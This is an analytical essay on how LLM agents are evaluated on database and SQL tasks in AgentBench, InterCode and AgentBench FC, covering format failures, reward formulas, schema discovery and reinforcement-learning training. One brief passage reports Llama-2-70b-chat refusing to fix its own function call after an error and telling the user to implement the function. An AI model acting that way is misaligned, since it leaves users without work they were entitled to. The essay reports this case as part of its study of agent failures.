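GPT-4 had therefore worked out everything it needed for the real statement, and it would probably have succeeded with one more round. The recorded failure is almost no evidence of poor database skill, but it is fair evidence of poor instruction-following, because the prompt spelled out the pattern and GPT-4 didn't follow it.

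In Claude 2's run on the Dunfermline Athletic question, two queries failed because they lacked backticks around a column name. Another query in its first reply included them, so Claude 2 could evidently format the name correctly. The error message was enough for it to fix the mistake when it tried again.

However, Claude 2 fixed only the name that the message pointed to, so it took two rounds to correct one mistake. An agent with a tight round limit could fail this way even if it understood every message.

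Liu and colleagues conclude from cases like this that models often fail because they can't use the feedback to find their own mistakes, especially in the database task. This seems unlikely to be the main cause of database failures, because in their results wrong answers and exceeded limits together account for only about 39% of those failures, and only some of these involve an SQL error.

One way to reconcile the two is that a model may react to an SQL error with a reply that has no valid action in it, and the run then counts as Invalid Format. *AgentTuning* (2023), a project that trained Llama 2 models on records of agent runs, describes a case from AgentBench's knowledge-graph task in which Llama-2-70b-chat, after an error, refused to correct its function call and told the user to implement the function instead. If database runs often ended like this, some of the 53.3% would be failures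 to recover from an error. Counting how many malformed replies came first in a run and how many came after an error message would show how often this happened.

### What Invalid Format measures

Liu and colleagues attribute Invalid Format mostly to poor instruction following, and suspect that some models fall back on patterns from their training. The rival reading is that the number is largely an artifact of a strict parser and a harness without retries. The three explanations predict different things:

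| Main cause | Effect of a reminder after a malformed reply | Where failures should concentrate |
|---|---|---|
| Poor instruction following | Small, since the model ignores the reminder too | In models that ignore instructions in other tasks as well |
| Habits from training | Large, if the reminder shows the right pattern | In models whose training used a similar format, whatever their size |
| No second chance | Large, and rescued runs pass about as often as others | In longer runs, across most models |

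Simple arithmetic supports the last explanation. If every run has five replies and each has a 14% chance of being malformed, format errors would end 53% of runs. Allowing one independent retry for each reply would reduce that to about 10%. But this calculation treats 27 very different models as one. If some of them broke the format in every run, retries would save far fewer runs.

The card-game results are a reason not to expect too much from retries. According to the earlier draft, models had five chances to reply in the correct format in the card game. If the final tests kept that rule, 38.5% of card-game runs ended as Invalid Format despite the extra chances. Retries alone may have helped little, especially at temperature 0, where a model tends to repeat itself.

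The differences between models fit the training explanation best. In the Llama 2 family, larger models broke the format less often: 14.6% of runs across all environments for the 7-billion-parameter model, 7.0% for the 13-billion one and 5.1% for the 70-billion one. The order is reversed in the Vicuna family, which consists of Llama models trained further on shared chats, with 4.1% at 7 billion, 8.7% at 13 billion and 11.2% at 33 billion. The largest Vicuna is also an older release than the other two. If Invalid Format mainly measured general ability, its rate should change in the same direction with size in both families.

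Later training work also suggests that much of the problem was unfamiliarity. *AgentTuning* found that its training noticeably reduced elementary errors, such as invalid actions and repetition, in three other AgentBench environments. It interprets this as a sign that Llama 2 already had the underlying ability but lacked suitable training. However, *Agent-FLAN* (2024), which studies how to design such training data, reports that most of this data mixes format with reasoning, and that models quickly overfit to the format without learning the reasoning. A low Invalid Format rate after training may therefore mean only that a model has memorized the format.

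*CMAT* (2024), which trains small models for agent tasks, uses AgentBench's outcome labels and reports an Invalid Format rate of 3.0%, probably for the database task. This is far below AgentBench's 53.3%, although the models and set-up differ. *CMAT* also reports that many models answer a database instruction with "OK" and never run any SQL.

The "OK" replies suggest that Invalid Format isn't just an artifact, because even a parser that tolerated missing labels would have nothing to run. The earlier AgentBench draft describes similar cases, in which a model doesn't attempt an action or apologizes that it can't control an operating system. In these runs the model has misunderstood its role, but they get the same label as replies that contain perfect SQL and lack one line.

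One badly formatted reply made a whole run fail because the harness was strict, and training probably explains much of why some models wrote more of these replies than others. The 2023 figures can't show how many of the runs that failed on format contained usable SQL, which users of the scores would most want to know. Finding out would require the transcripts or an experiment that changes only the format.

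## InterCode: what error feedback and extra rounds add

AgentBench's harness ends a run at the first malformed reply, so its scores don't measure how well agents recover from one. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) gives agents up to ten rounds, and a faulty query uses up only one. GPT-4 solved 9.1% of the SQL tasks in a single attempt and 73.7% in up to ten rounds.

Such a gain could come from looking up the tables, from repairing faulty SQL or, in this comparison, from seeing the score after every query. For GPT-3.5, most of the gain came from looking up the tables.

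### What the agent sees and does

InterCode is a framework for interactive coding tests in SQL, Python and Bash. Its SQL tasks come from the development set of Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset. The InterCode team converted the set's 20 databases to MySQL, put them in a Docker container and kept all 1,034 questions, each with a reference query. No question asks for a change to the data, so the harness doesn't need to check the database's state.

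The agent starts with less information than in AgentBench. Its prompt contains the question and mentions a MySQL database, but gives no table or column names. The agent can find these with `SHOW TABLES`, which lists the tables, and `DESC`, which lists a table's columns. After each action, the harness returns the output or MySQL's error message, up to 1,000 tokens.

When the agent sends the word `submit`, the harness grades the output of the agent's latest action, so the agent never has to write out its answer. This prevents correct answers from being marked wrong for their format, such as "1,600" for 1600. But an agent that finds the right rows and then runs one more query to check something must repeat the earlier query before it submits.

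### The reward formula

The harness compares the agent's latest output with the output of the reference query. If A is the agent's list of records and G the reference list, the reward is

R = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G| × (τ + 1) / 2

The first factor is the number of records that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either, counting duplicates. The second factor depends on the order of the shared records, measured by Kendall's τ. This is the share of record pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (same order). An error message scores 0.

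Suppose an agent must use the invented `parcels` table to list the ids of all parcels for Oslo, heaviest first. The reference output is 4, 1, 3.

| Agent's output | Overlap | Order factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 3 | 3/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4, 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 3, 1, 4 | 3/3 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the agent left out both the city and the sorting. Three of the four ids are in both lists. Of the three pairs they form, only 1 and 3 are in the right order, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 and the order factor is 1/3. In the last row, the agent returned exactly the right parcels but in reverse order, and it scores no better than an error message. The reward therefore doesn't consistently reflect how close a query is to the correct one.

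InterCode's success rate counts only runs with a reward of 1, so its headline figures are as strictly pass or fail as AgentBench's. Partial scores matter only as feedback or for training.

AgentBench ignores row order, so a ranking in the wrong order can pass, but InterCode's formula applies the order penalty to every question, including ones that don't specify an order. For example, one task is to list the id, name and number of countries of each continent. Its reference query has no `ORDER BY`, so a correct query could return the same rows in a different order and fail. Column order matters too, so ("Ross", 29) gets no credit if the reference record is (29, "Ross").

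### Results by model and by prompt

Yang and colleagues tested seven models under two conditions. In Single Turn, the harness grades the model's first query. In Try Again, the model gets up to ten rounds, and the run stops as soon as a query earns a reward of 1.

| Model | Single Turn | Try Again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 73.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10.5% | 47.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 7.4% | 15.6% |
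| text-bison-001 | 11.5% | 12.9% |
| chat-bison-001 | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| StarChat-16B | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.6% | 6.3% |

In Single Turn, GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo scored about the same because both had to guess the names of tables they had never seen. With ten rounds, GPT-4 led by 26 points, solving 87.5% of the easy tasks and 52.4% of the hardest. Google's two bison models and StarChat gained two points or less from the extra rounds. The open models, Vicuna and StarChat, were limited to 100 tokens per reply, which may have cut off some of their longer queries. OpenAI's models were allowed 512.

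InterCode also tests gpt-3.5-turbo with two prompts that call for explicit reasoning. In ReAct, the model writes a thought before each action. In Plan & Solve, it writes a plan and then carries it out.

| | Single Turn | Try Again | ReAct | Plan & Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10.5% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 49.1% |
| Average rounds | 1 | 7.25 | 5.30 | 4.29 |
| Inadmissible actions | – | 46.4% | 6.9% | 16.2% |
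| Agent sees its score | No | Yes | No | No |
| What ends the run | The first query | A reward of 1, or the limit | The agent's decision, or the limit | The agent's decision |
| Worked examples in the prompt | No | No | Yes | Yes, of plans |

An action is inadmissible if the environment can't parse or execute it, so the category includes most SQL errors. GPT-4 has no ReAct or Plan & Solve result.

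ReAct's lead over Try Again reflects more than the value of reasoning. The Try Again prompt allows the model to write only code, while ReAct's prompt demonstrates the skill the tasks require. It includes a worked example in which an agent guesses a table name, gets an error, runs `SHOW TABLES` and `DESC`, and learns what it needs to write the query.

The choice of prompt also changes which tasks the model solves, so a success rate on InterCode reflects both the prompt and the model. The model solved 708 tasks under at least one of ReAct and Plan & Solve, but only 407 under both. It solved the other 301, or 29% of the whole test, under only one of the two prompts.

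### How success grows with the rounds

With Try Again, the success rate rises over the rounds and then levels off. It can't fall, because a run counts as solved once any query earns a reward of 1. But an agent that has to decide when to stop can do worse with more rounds, since it may replace a correct query with a wrong one.

Yang and colleagues attribute the plateau to models losing track of a growing history. In late rounds, the models often repeated earlier actions or ignored the latest output. The error rates fit this description. For gpt-3.5-turbo with Try Again, 90.2% of first actions were inadmissible, mostly because the model invented table and column names. The rate fell to 46.4% in the second round and 31.1% in the fifth, then rose and stayed between 43% and 52% from the sixth round on.

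Selection explains at least some of that late rise. Runs that succeed drop out, so the later rounds contain only the tasks that are hard for the model. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports that accuracy falls steadily as the number of interactions increases, but selection may contribute here too, because questions that need only one interaction are probably easier to begin with. In *MARS-SQL* (2025), a trained agent with a nominal limit of five rounds used only one on 1,116 questions and used more on harder ones.

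A fairer test varies the round limit on the same questions. *Progress-SQL* (2026) did this on Spider and on BIRD, another text-to-SQL dataset, and accuracy improved as the limit rose from one round to four. The paper attributes the problems of longer runs to accumulated context and over-correction, in which the model drifts from the original question.

The useful number of rounds also depends on training and the task. In *TRUST-SQL*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a limit of 10 rounds and got their best result by allowing it 15 in the test. With a training limit of 12, the agent's runs became much longer and its accuracy fell sharply. In *HarnessSQL*, Yang and colleagues trained on example runs with a median of 16 rounds, more than InterCode allows.

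### Discovering the schema

Yang and colleagues repeated the InterCode comparison with the database's schema, which describes its tables and columns, in the prompt. They wanted to find out how much of the gain came from discovering the schema.

| Model | Single Turn, no schema | Try Again, no schema | Single Turn, schema given | Try Again, schema given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10.5% | 47.3% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
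| text-bison-001 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| chat-bison-001 | 7.9% | 9.9% | 49.2% | 54.9% |

For gpt-3.5-turbo, ten rounds added 36.8 points without the schema and 4.9 points with it, so giving the model the schema removed about 87% of the gain. A single attempt with the schema (67.9%) scored higher than ReAct without it (58.7%). The 4.9 points equal 15% of the tasks the model failed in one attempt, so they aren't negligible, and the gain was larger on the two harder levels (6 to 8 points) than on the easy one (2 points). But the InterCode paper's claim that models "still benefit greatly" from interaction when they have the schema seems too strong.

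The paper is not quite clear about whether the added schema covered all tables or only those necessary for the question, since it describes the schema both ways. If the prompt listed only the necessary tables, the agent had less selecting to do, and the single-attempt scores somewhat overstate its ability. GPT-4 was not part of this comparison, so its gain of 64.6 points cannot be divided in the same way.

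With Try Again, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 72.8% when it was given the schema but only 47.3% when it had to find the tables itself, although ten rounds are enough to look up the tables of a small database. Exploring a database is a separate skill, and newer work suggests that models can learn it through training. Jian and colleagues tested models on BIRD with and without the schema. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 29.3% without the schema and 46.3% with it. After training on exploration, the same model scored 64.9% without the schema and 64.8% with it. The larger Qwen3-8B gained only two points from the schema even before this training.

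In one of their training runs, which had no preliminary stage of supervised examples, the agent also learned the shortcut of requesting every table and column in its first round. This revealed the whole hidden schema at the start, which works on a small database but would overload the context on a large one.

### Repairing SQL errors

Error messages help an agent only when its mistake triggers one. With ReAct, gpt-3.5-turbo made about 0.4 inadmissible actions per run, compared with about 3.4 with Try Again, yet 41% of its ReAct runs failed. Many of those runs must have ended with a query that ran without an error but returned the wrong rows.

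Jian and colleagues saw a similar shift when they classified the failures of Qwen3-8B on BIRD. When the agent could explore and then submit a query without testing it, invented table or column names caused 26.4% of its failures. That share fell to 14.2% when the agent had to run the query and look at the result first, and to 2.8% when it also had to state which tables and columns it had verified before writing any SQL. As invented names became rarer, failures from faulty query logic rose from 268 to 330, and on some questions the agent went from getting an error message to getting a wrong result without one.

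Other results also show that code that runs more often isn't always correct more often. According to *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote SQL that failed from syntax errors less often than Qwen2.5-72B's, but both solved noticeably fewer tasks. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) gave models access to a compiler, a program that rejects malformed code with an error message. For one small model, the share of programs that compiled rose by 79.4 percentage points to 97.4%, but the number of correct solutions across the models didn't change significantly.

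Practice at recovering from errors may still help a little. In *HarnessSQL*, Yang and colleagues trained one model on full runs, including queries the harness had rejected for containing SQL comments, and another on the same runs without these rejections. The first model scored 30.4% and the second 28.2%, a difference of three tasks out of 135, which could easily be chance.

### Seeing the score

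In Try Again, the harness sends the model the output and the score, called the reward, after each action. According to the prompt, a reward closer to 1 means a command closer to the correct answer. The harness computes the reward from the reference query, which a user with a real question doesn't have, so an agent in real use would never see this number.

The agent can use the score to see whether it should keep searching, and the automatic stop at 1 means it doesn't have to decide when it is done. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether "parcels for Oslo" includes the one still waiting. It can try one reading, see a reward of 0, and try the other. With ReAct, it would have to choose between them. A Try Again success therefore requires only that at least one of up to ten queries was right, whereas to succeed with ReAct the agent must find the answer and recognize it.

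The gain from Single Turn to Try Again therefore overstates what execution feedback alone would add. The gain from Try Again to ReAct probably understates the advantage of ReAct's prompt, because ReAct did better without receiving the score.

The score can also mislead the model. One task is to find the TV channel of a series with a certain episode, and then the channel's series name. In the ReAct run, the model found channel 700 with one query, looked up its name with another, and correctly submitted "Sky Radio". In the Try Again run, it guessed several wrong names and then, in the seventh round, joined the two tables on the right columns. Judging by the column names and values in the ReAct run, this query should have returned both 700 and "Sky Radio". The reference contains only the name, so the extra column would have reduced the reward to 0. The model had apparently found the answer,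 but the feedback marked it as completely wrong, and the model kept changing its query until the rounds ran out.

InterCode didn't run Try Again without the score, so how much the score added overall is uncertain. With the schema in the prompt, repairing SQL, looking at the stored values and seeing the score together added 4.9 points for gpt-3.5-turbo, so the score alone probably added less. It may have added more without the schema.

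Later work points to an effect of similar size. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, ran GPT-4o-mini on InterCode's SQL tasks without showing it any score before the end. It solved 75% of the tasks with one run each, and 82% when a perfect judge picked the best of five runs. *Review, Refine, Repeat* (2025) fed a verifier's scores back to the model between attempts and gained 3 to 6 points over its baselines on text-to-SQL and sketch-to-code tasks. None of these experiments isolates the reward in Try Again, but all suggest that it added several points rather than several dozen.

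The human baseline is too small to show how GPT-4's 73.7% compares with human performance. The InterCode team members, all proficient in SQL, tried 15 of the tasks with the same ten-round limit and solved 13. The 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 62% to 96%, which includes GPT-4's score. They split a question into several small queries, while the models usually tried to answer it with one large query.

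### Newer runs on the same tasks

The 2023 figures describe models that have since been replaced, but researchers still use InterCode. Without changing the model, GPT-4o-mini, Sarukkai and colleagues raised the agent's success rate from 75% to 79% by adding records of its own earlier successes to its prompt, and to 82% by selecting the most useful records.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, ran three small open models on 1,014 of the tasks, after removing some with faulty reference queries. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 71.3%, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 67.4% and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 50.0%. The limit was again ten rounds, but the prompt included the schema and showed no score, and the agent decided when to submit. These results should therefore be compared with gpt-3.5-turbo's results with the schema, 67.9% and 72.8%, rather than with its 47.3%. None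 of these runs used a leading 2026 model.

The output-format rules also changed. The 2023 Try Again prompt requires a code fence and forbids any other text, while the prompt Mammen and colleagues used forbids code fences and requires a line of reasoning and a line with the action.

Other papers use a different measure. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) uses 200 of the tasks and reports the overlap between the agent's records and the correct ones. This gives credit for partly correct results, so the paper's figures aren't comparable to success rates.

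Mammen and colleagues also tried a realistic substitute for the visible score: a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a run would succeed. For the larger Qwen model on SQL, the classifier ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 84% of the time, compared with 62% for a prediction based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. An agent could use this prediction to decide whether to submit or keep looking, without access to the reference answer.

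## AgentBench with function calls and later models

In October 2025, Liu and colleagues replaced AgentBench's text patterns with function calls. The new version, AgentBench FC, keeps five of the eight environments: the database, the operating system, the knowledge graph, household tasks and web shopping. The agent now sends its SQL as a structured call to a named tool, so it can no longer fail a run by leaving out an `Action` line or a code fence. Database scores are much higher than in 2023, but the models and several other parts of the test changed too.

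### The same action in both forms

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTRL*, describe the new version and a system for training agents on it. Their database prompt offers the model two tools, `execute_sql` and `commit_final_answer`. Here are both actions for the invented question about parcels sent to Oslo (the argument names in the last column are illustrative):

| Step | Text version | Function-call version |
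|---|---|---|
| Query | `Action: Operation`, then a code fence marked `sql` around `SELECT SUM(weight_g) FROM parcels WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND status = 'sent';` | `execute_sql` with `{"query": "SELECT SUM(weight_g) FROM parcels WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND status = 'sent';"}` |
| Answer | `Action: Answer`, then `Final Answer: ["1600"]` | `commit_final_answer` with `{"answers": ["1600"]}` |

Function calling moves the parsing out of the harness. The model still generates text, including a tool name and arguments in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Software on the model provider's side, or on the server that runs the model, extracts the call and passes it to the harness. Some servers prevent malformed calls with constrained decoding, which lets the model pick only words that fit the required structure.

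| Error | Text version | Function-call version |
|---|---|---|
| No `Action` label | Ends the run | Can't happen |
| SQL without a code fence | Ends the run | Can't happen |
| SQL or answer in ordinary prose | Ends the run | Still possible, because the reply contains no call |
| Unknown tool, missing argument or invalid JSON | Can't happen | New |
| "1600 grams" instead of 1600 | Fails the answer check | Fails the answer check |
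| No answer before the rounds run out | Fails | Fails |

Invalid JSON is a realistic problem for SQL. JSON strings are enclosed in double quotes, so every double quote inside a query needs a backslash before it. If a model omits the backslashes, the function call is invalid even when the SQL is correct.

The new prompt also keeps some of the old rules. It still requires SQL on one line and states that only the first SQL code block will be run, although the calls contain no code blocks. It also still states that a reply matching no pattern will cause immediate failure. One new rule requires the model to submit its answer through the tool and not in the text of its reply. Under the knowledge-graph prompt, by contrast, the model must write `Final Answer:` and a variable's number as text, and must not call a tool once it has the answer.

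Some models struggled to produce valid function calls. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, couldn't do so in the household task until Zhang and colleagues added a worked example to its prompt. GLM-4-9B, also open, needed training on examples of the call format before the main training could start. In the database task, by contrast, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B submitted an answer in 95.7% of its runs and reached the task limit in the other 4.3%. None of its runs ended on a format error, compared with 53.3% for the average model in 2023. Either the model always produced a usable call, or the harness let it continue when it didn't.

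### Database scores in AgentBench FC

Zhang and colleagues ran each model four times at temperature 0.8, a setting that makes its word choice somewhat random, and averaged the results. They then trained several open models on all five environments.

| Model | Without this training | After training on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 68.5% | – |
| o4-mini | 63.4% | – |
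| GPT-5 | 63.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4% | 72.2% |

The trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4, but this isn't good evidence that it is better with databases. It was trained on this environment, while Claude was given only the prompt. The gap is also too small to matter. Each model's four runs differed by only about a point, but that spread doesn't include the effect of which questions happen to be in the test. If the test set still has 300 items, this adds a standard error of up to 2.6 points to each score.

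Model size and release date don't predict the scores well. The untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, and GPT-5 scored 5 points lower than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Extra reasoning didn't help the Claude models either. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 both scored 68.4% with it.

The score is the share of runs that reach an answer multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. The average model in 2023 reached an answer in 37.9% of runs and was right in 34% of those, for a score of 13.0%. The untrained Qwen2.5-14B reaches an answer in 95.7% of runs and is right in 51% of those, for a score of 48.4%. The share of runs that reach an answer is 2.5 times as high, compared with 1.5 times for the share of answers that are right. A more forgiving interface should produce the larger increase, but so would a model that follows instructions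 better.

### Four scores for GPT-3.5

AgentBench FC's published scores don't isolate the effect of function calls, which would require running the same model on the same items with both interfaces and changing nothing else. The models are newer, the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the prompt changed, and the database now runs on MySQL 8. Newer models may also have trained on the test items. Zhang and colleagues call their version "refined", so the items or the scoring may have changed too.

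Several teams have tested GPT-3.5 on the database task, which makes it the closest thing to a constant across their studies. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with AgentBench's text actions. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with function calls in their own harness.

| Test | Interface | GPT-3.5's database score |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft of the AgentBench paper | Text | 15.0% |
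| AgentBench paper, 2023 | Text | 36.7% |
| Gu and colleagues | Text | 57.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Function calls | 63.3% |

Based on the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the gain from the published 36.7% to their 63.3% to fewer parsing failures. But GPT-3.5 had already reached 57.3% with text actions, so most of the rise seems possible without function calls. The 6-point difference between 57.3% and 63.3% is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and a later one may follow the text format better. AgentBench's code may also have become more tolerant.

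GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, scoring 59.0% with Gu and colleagues' text actions and 74.0% with Zhu and colleagues' function calls, a gap of about four standard errors. However, the full-size GPT-5 scored only 63.2% with function calls in AgentBench FC. The smaller model is unlikely to be 11 points better at this task, so Zhu and colleagues' setup is probably easier for reasons other than the function calls.

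### The database task in a shared framework

Zhu and colleagues moved seven agent benchmarks into a single harness to compare models on all of them. For AgentBench's database task, they replaced MySQL with SQLite, a simpler system that keeps each database in a file. The agent runs at temperature 0, has up to 20 steps, and gets the same kind of feedback as in AgentBench.

The harness also penalizes format errors less severely. A run ends properly only when the agent calls a tool named `final_answer`. If the agent replies in plain text, the harness can treat the reply as an error, ask for another attempt and warn against repeating the mistake. The shared system prompt has about 120 lines and includes worked examples of tool use. AgentBench's 2023 database task had neither retries nor a worked example, so a comparison with the old scores can't separate the effects of the new format, the milder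 penalty and the better instructions.

The check on the result also differs, although Zhu and colleagues say they preserved AgentBench's evaluation rule. They print instructions for a language model that judges the database runs. For a question, the judge accepts any answer with the same meaning as the stored one, so "1600 grams" could pass. If the stored answer is an SQL statement, the agent must have run the same statement, apart from small differences in case and spacing.

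That second rule is stricter than AgentBench's state check. Suppose the stored statement marks a parcel as sent with `WHERE id = 3`, and the agent uses `WHERE city = 'Oslo' AND status = 'waiting'`. Even if both statements change the same row, the judge should reject the agent's. The framework can also compare final database states, and a sample configuration for this task uses that method, so the stricter rule may not have applied to every change. The judge seems reliable. On 300 runs from several benchmarks, its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human labels (Cohen's κ of 0.95, where 1 is full agreement).

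| Model | AgentBench, 2023 | Shared framework | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | – | 74.3% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | – | 74.0% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 71.3% | 7.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% | 2.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.0% | 55.5% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | – | 53.7% | 2.3 |

Llama-2-70B gained the most, although it had no training in tool calls and had to write the JSON by following the prompt. It used about three times as many steps as GPT-3.5 and six times as many input tokens, probably because it often wrote a bad call, got an error and tried again. AgentBench's 2023 harness didn't allow such retries. But under the shared framework, Llama-2-70B's score fell from 8.0% to 2.0% on the knowledge graph and from 21.3% to 0.6% in the card game.

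The ranking is still hard to explain by ability alone. Qwen3-235B, a much newer model, scored about 10 points lower than GPT-3.5 and slightly lower than Llama-2-70B. It also used the fewest steps, so it may have answered without checking how the table stores its values.

The top-scoring models, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the trained Qwen models, all scored between 70% and 75%, in two different setups. Some items may have a wrong or ambiguous stored answer, which would lower every model's score, but confirming this would require an audit of the items. These are the newest database scores here, and they do not include the leading models of late 2026.

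### What still fails in the shared framework

Zhu and colleagues also used a language model to label the failed runs. The percentages they report are for all of their main benchmarks combined, so they describe the database task only loosely. A run can have several labels, and the percentages are shares of labels, not of runs.

| Label | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
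| Valid action that doesn't serve the goal | 52.1% | 49.2% | 71.6% | 31.8% |
| Reply that the harness can't parse | 16.9% | at most 5.5% | at most 14.8% | 37.8% |
| Nonexistent tool or invalid arguments | – | 12.9% | 13.6% | at most 5.9% |
| Step limit reached | – | 32.4% | – | 24.5% |

The "at most" figures are what remains after subtracting the model's other published shares from 100%.

Models still make format errors when they use function calls. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the most common error label was unparseable replies, ahead of poor reasoning. GPT-5-mini gave few unparseable replies but often called tools that don't exist or passed invalid arguments, a kind of format error that function calls introduce.

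These labels differ in meaning from AgentBench's Invalid Format. In the shared framework, an agent can recover from an unparseable reply, so a parsing-failure label implies that the agent either kept making the mistake or lost too many steps to it. The labels also cover only failed runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 71.3% of the database tasks, so parsing failures caused at most 28.7% of its runs there to fail.

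### Rewards and training data

Zhang and colleagues trained their models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior in successful runs more likely. The reward is 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one, and −0.2 for a run that ends abnormally by exceeding the maximum number of rounds or the maximum response length.

The size of a reward matters only in comparison with other attempts at the same task. The model attempts each task eight times, and the training method computes an advantage for each run:

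advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes a run's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of the eight runs are correct, four are wrong and two exceed the round limit. The average reward is (2 − 0.4)/8 = 0.2, and the standard deviation is 0.47. The advantages are about 1.7 for a correct run, −0.4 for a wrong one and −0.9 for one that exceeded the limit.

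Now suppose no run is correct: six submit a wrong answer and two exceed the limit. Without the penalty, all eight rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the task. With it, each wrong answer gets an advantage of about 0.6 and each unfinished run gets −1.7. The model therefore learns to submit something, even if it has no idea of the answer. (The system also rescales the advantages within each environment, which changes these numbers.)

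This is sensible for a test in which an unfinished run always fails, but it trains the model to follow the format rules as well as to solve tasks. It is also poorly suited to real use, where a user may prefer no answer to a wrong one.

In the database task, training raised the share of runs with a submitted answer from 95.7% to 99.3%. If the answers had been right as often as before, this would have raised the score by only about 2 points, from 48.4% to 50.2%. The other 22 points of the gain came from more accurate answers, as the share of submitted answers that were right rose from 51% to 73%.

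Some of that improvement probably comes from better SQL. The training data for the database task included the training questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL dataset, and new tasks written by o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of it may also come from learning the test's answer format, such as giving a bare number instead of a sentence. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

### Training on other tasks

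Zhang and colleagues also trained five separate copies of Qwen2.5-14B, each on one environment, and tested every copy on all five.

| Trained on | Database | Household | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.4% | 8.7% | 35.3% | 26.0% | 17.6% |
| Database | 73.9% | 0.2% | 26.2% | 43.1% | 16.0% |
| Household | 49.7% | 89.7% | 22.3% | 33.7% | 15.9% |
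| Knowledge graph | 57.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% | 40.3% | 19.5% |
| Operating system | 58.2% | 5.7% | 25.3% | 39.8% | 22.0% |
| Web shopping | 57.9% | 0.0% | 30.7% | 40.1% | 60.3% |
| All five | 72.2% | 91.5% | 72.8% | 43.6% | 58.5% |

Three of the copies were never trained on the database task but still gained 9 to 10 points on it, more than a third of the 25.5-point gain from database training. The differences are much larger than the spread between repeated runs, but each row comes from a single training run, and a second one might give a somewhat different result.

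One explanation is that these copies learned the shared interface, getting better at writing valid calls and at submitting an answer in time. For the database task, this can account for less than half of the gain. The untrained model failed to submit an answer in only 4.3% of its runs, so turning all of those failures into successes would have raised the score by only 4.3 points.

Learning to submit short, exact answers could also explain the operating-system copy's gain, since its prompt asks for answers such as a single number. But the web-shopping and knowledge-graph copies gained as much, even though the web-shopping agent buys a product and writes no answer, and the knowledge-graph agent names a variable in plain text, which the database prompt forbids. The household results also count against the interface explanation, because that environment uses function calls too and its copy gained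 only 1.3 points.

Better general skill at multi-step tasks should have raised scores almost everywhere, but training on any other single environment lowered the household score, in two cases to almost zero. After training on all five environments, the 32-billion-parameter model improved only slightly on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of function calling with unfamiliar tools. Its overall score rose from 59.9% to 61.4%, and its score on multi-turn tasks from 16.2% to 19.2%.

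The results fit better with a narrower skill, which is composing a query, command or search, reading what comes back and deciding what to try next. The knowledge graph, operating system and web shopping tasks all require this skill, as does the database task. In the household task, the agent has one tool and picks each action from a list, so it gets no practice at composing queries or commands.

The temperature may also have contributed. At 0.8, a model sometimes picks an unlikely word and spoils a query it could have written correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's choices less varied, so training on almost any task could reduce these slips. Testing the untrained model at temperature 0 would show how much of the 9 to 10 points they explain.

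The gains in the operating-system scores seem to come more from learning to finish on time. Every copy improved on these tasks, and the one trained on databases scored higher (43.1%) than the one trained on the operating system (39.8%). Before training, 44% of the model's operating-system runs hit the task limit, so it had much more to gain from submitting on time.

### Training on the benchmark's own interface

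A model trained on a benchmark's own actions may learn what they do or memorize how they look, and its score on the original interface is the same either way. Gu and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by renaming the actions and keeping the tasks the same.

Each environment has two new versions. One replaces the action names with synonyms, so in the database task the agent writes `Action: Execute` to run SQL and `Action: Reply` to answer. The other replaces the names with meaningless symbols. The prompt still explains every action in full, so the agent has all the information it needs.

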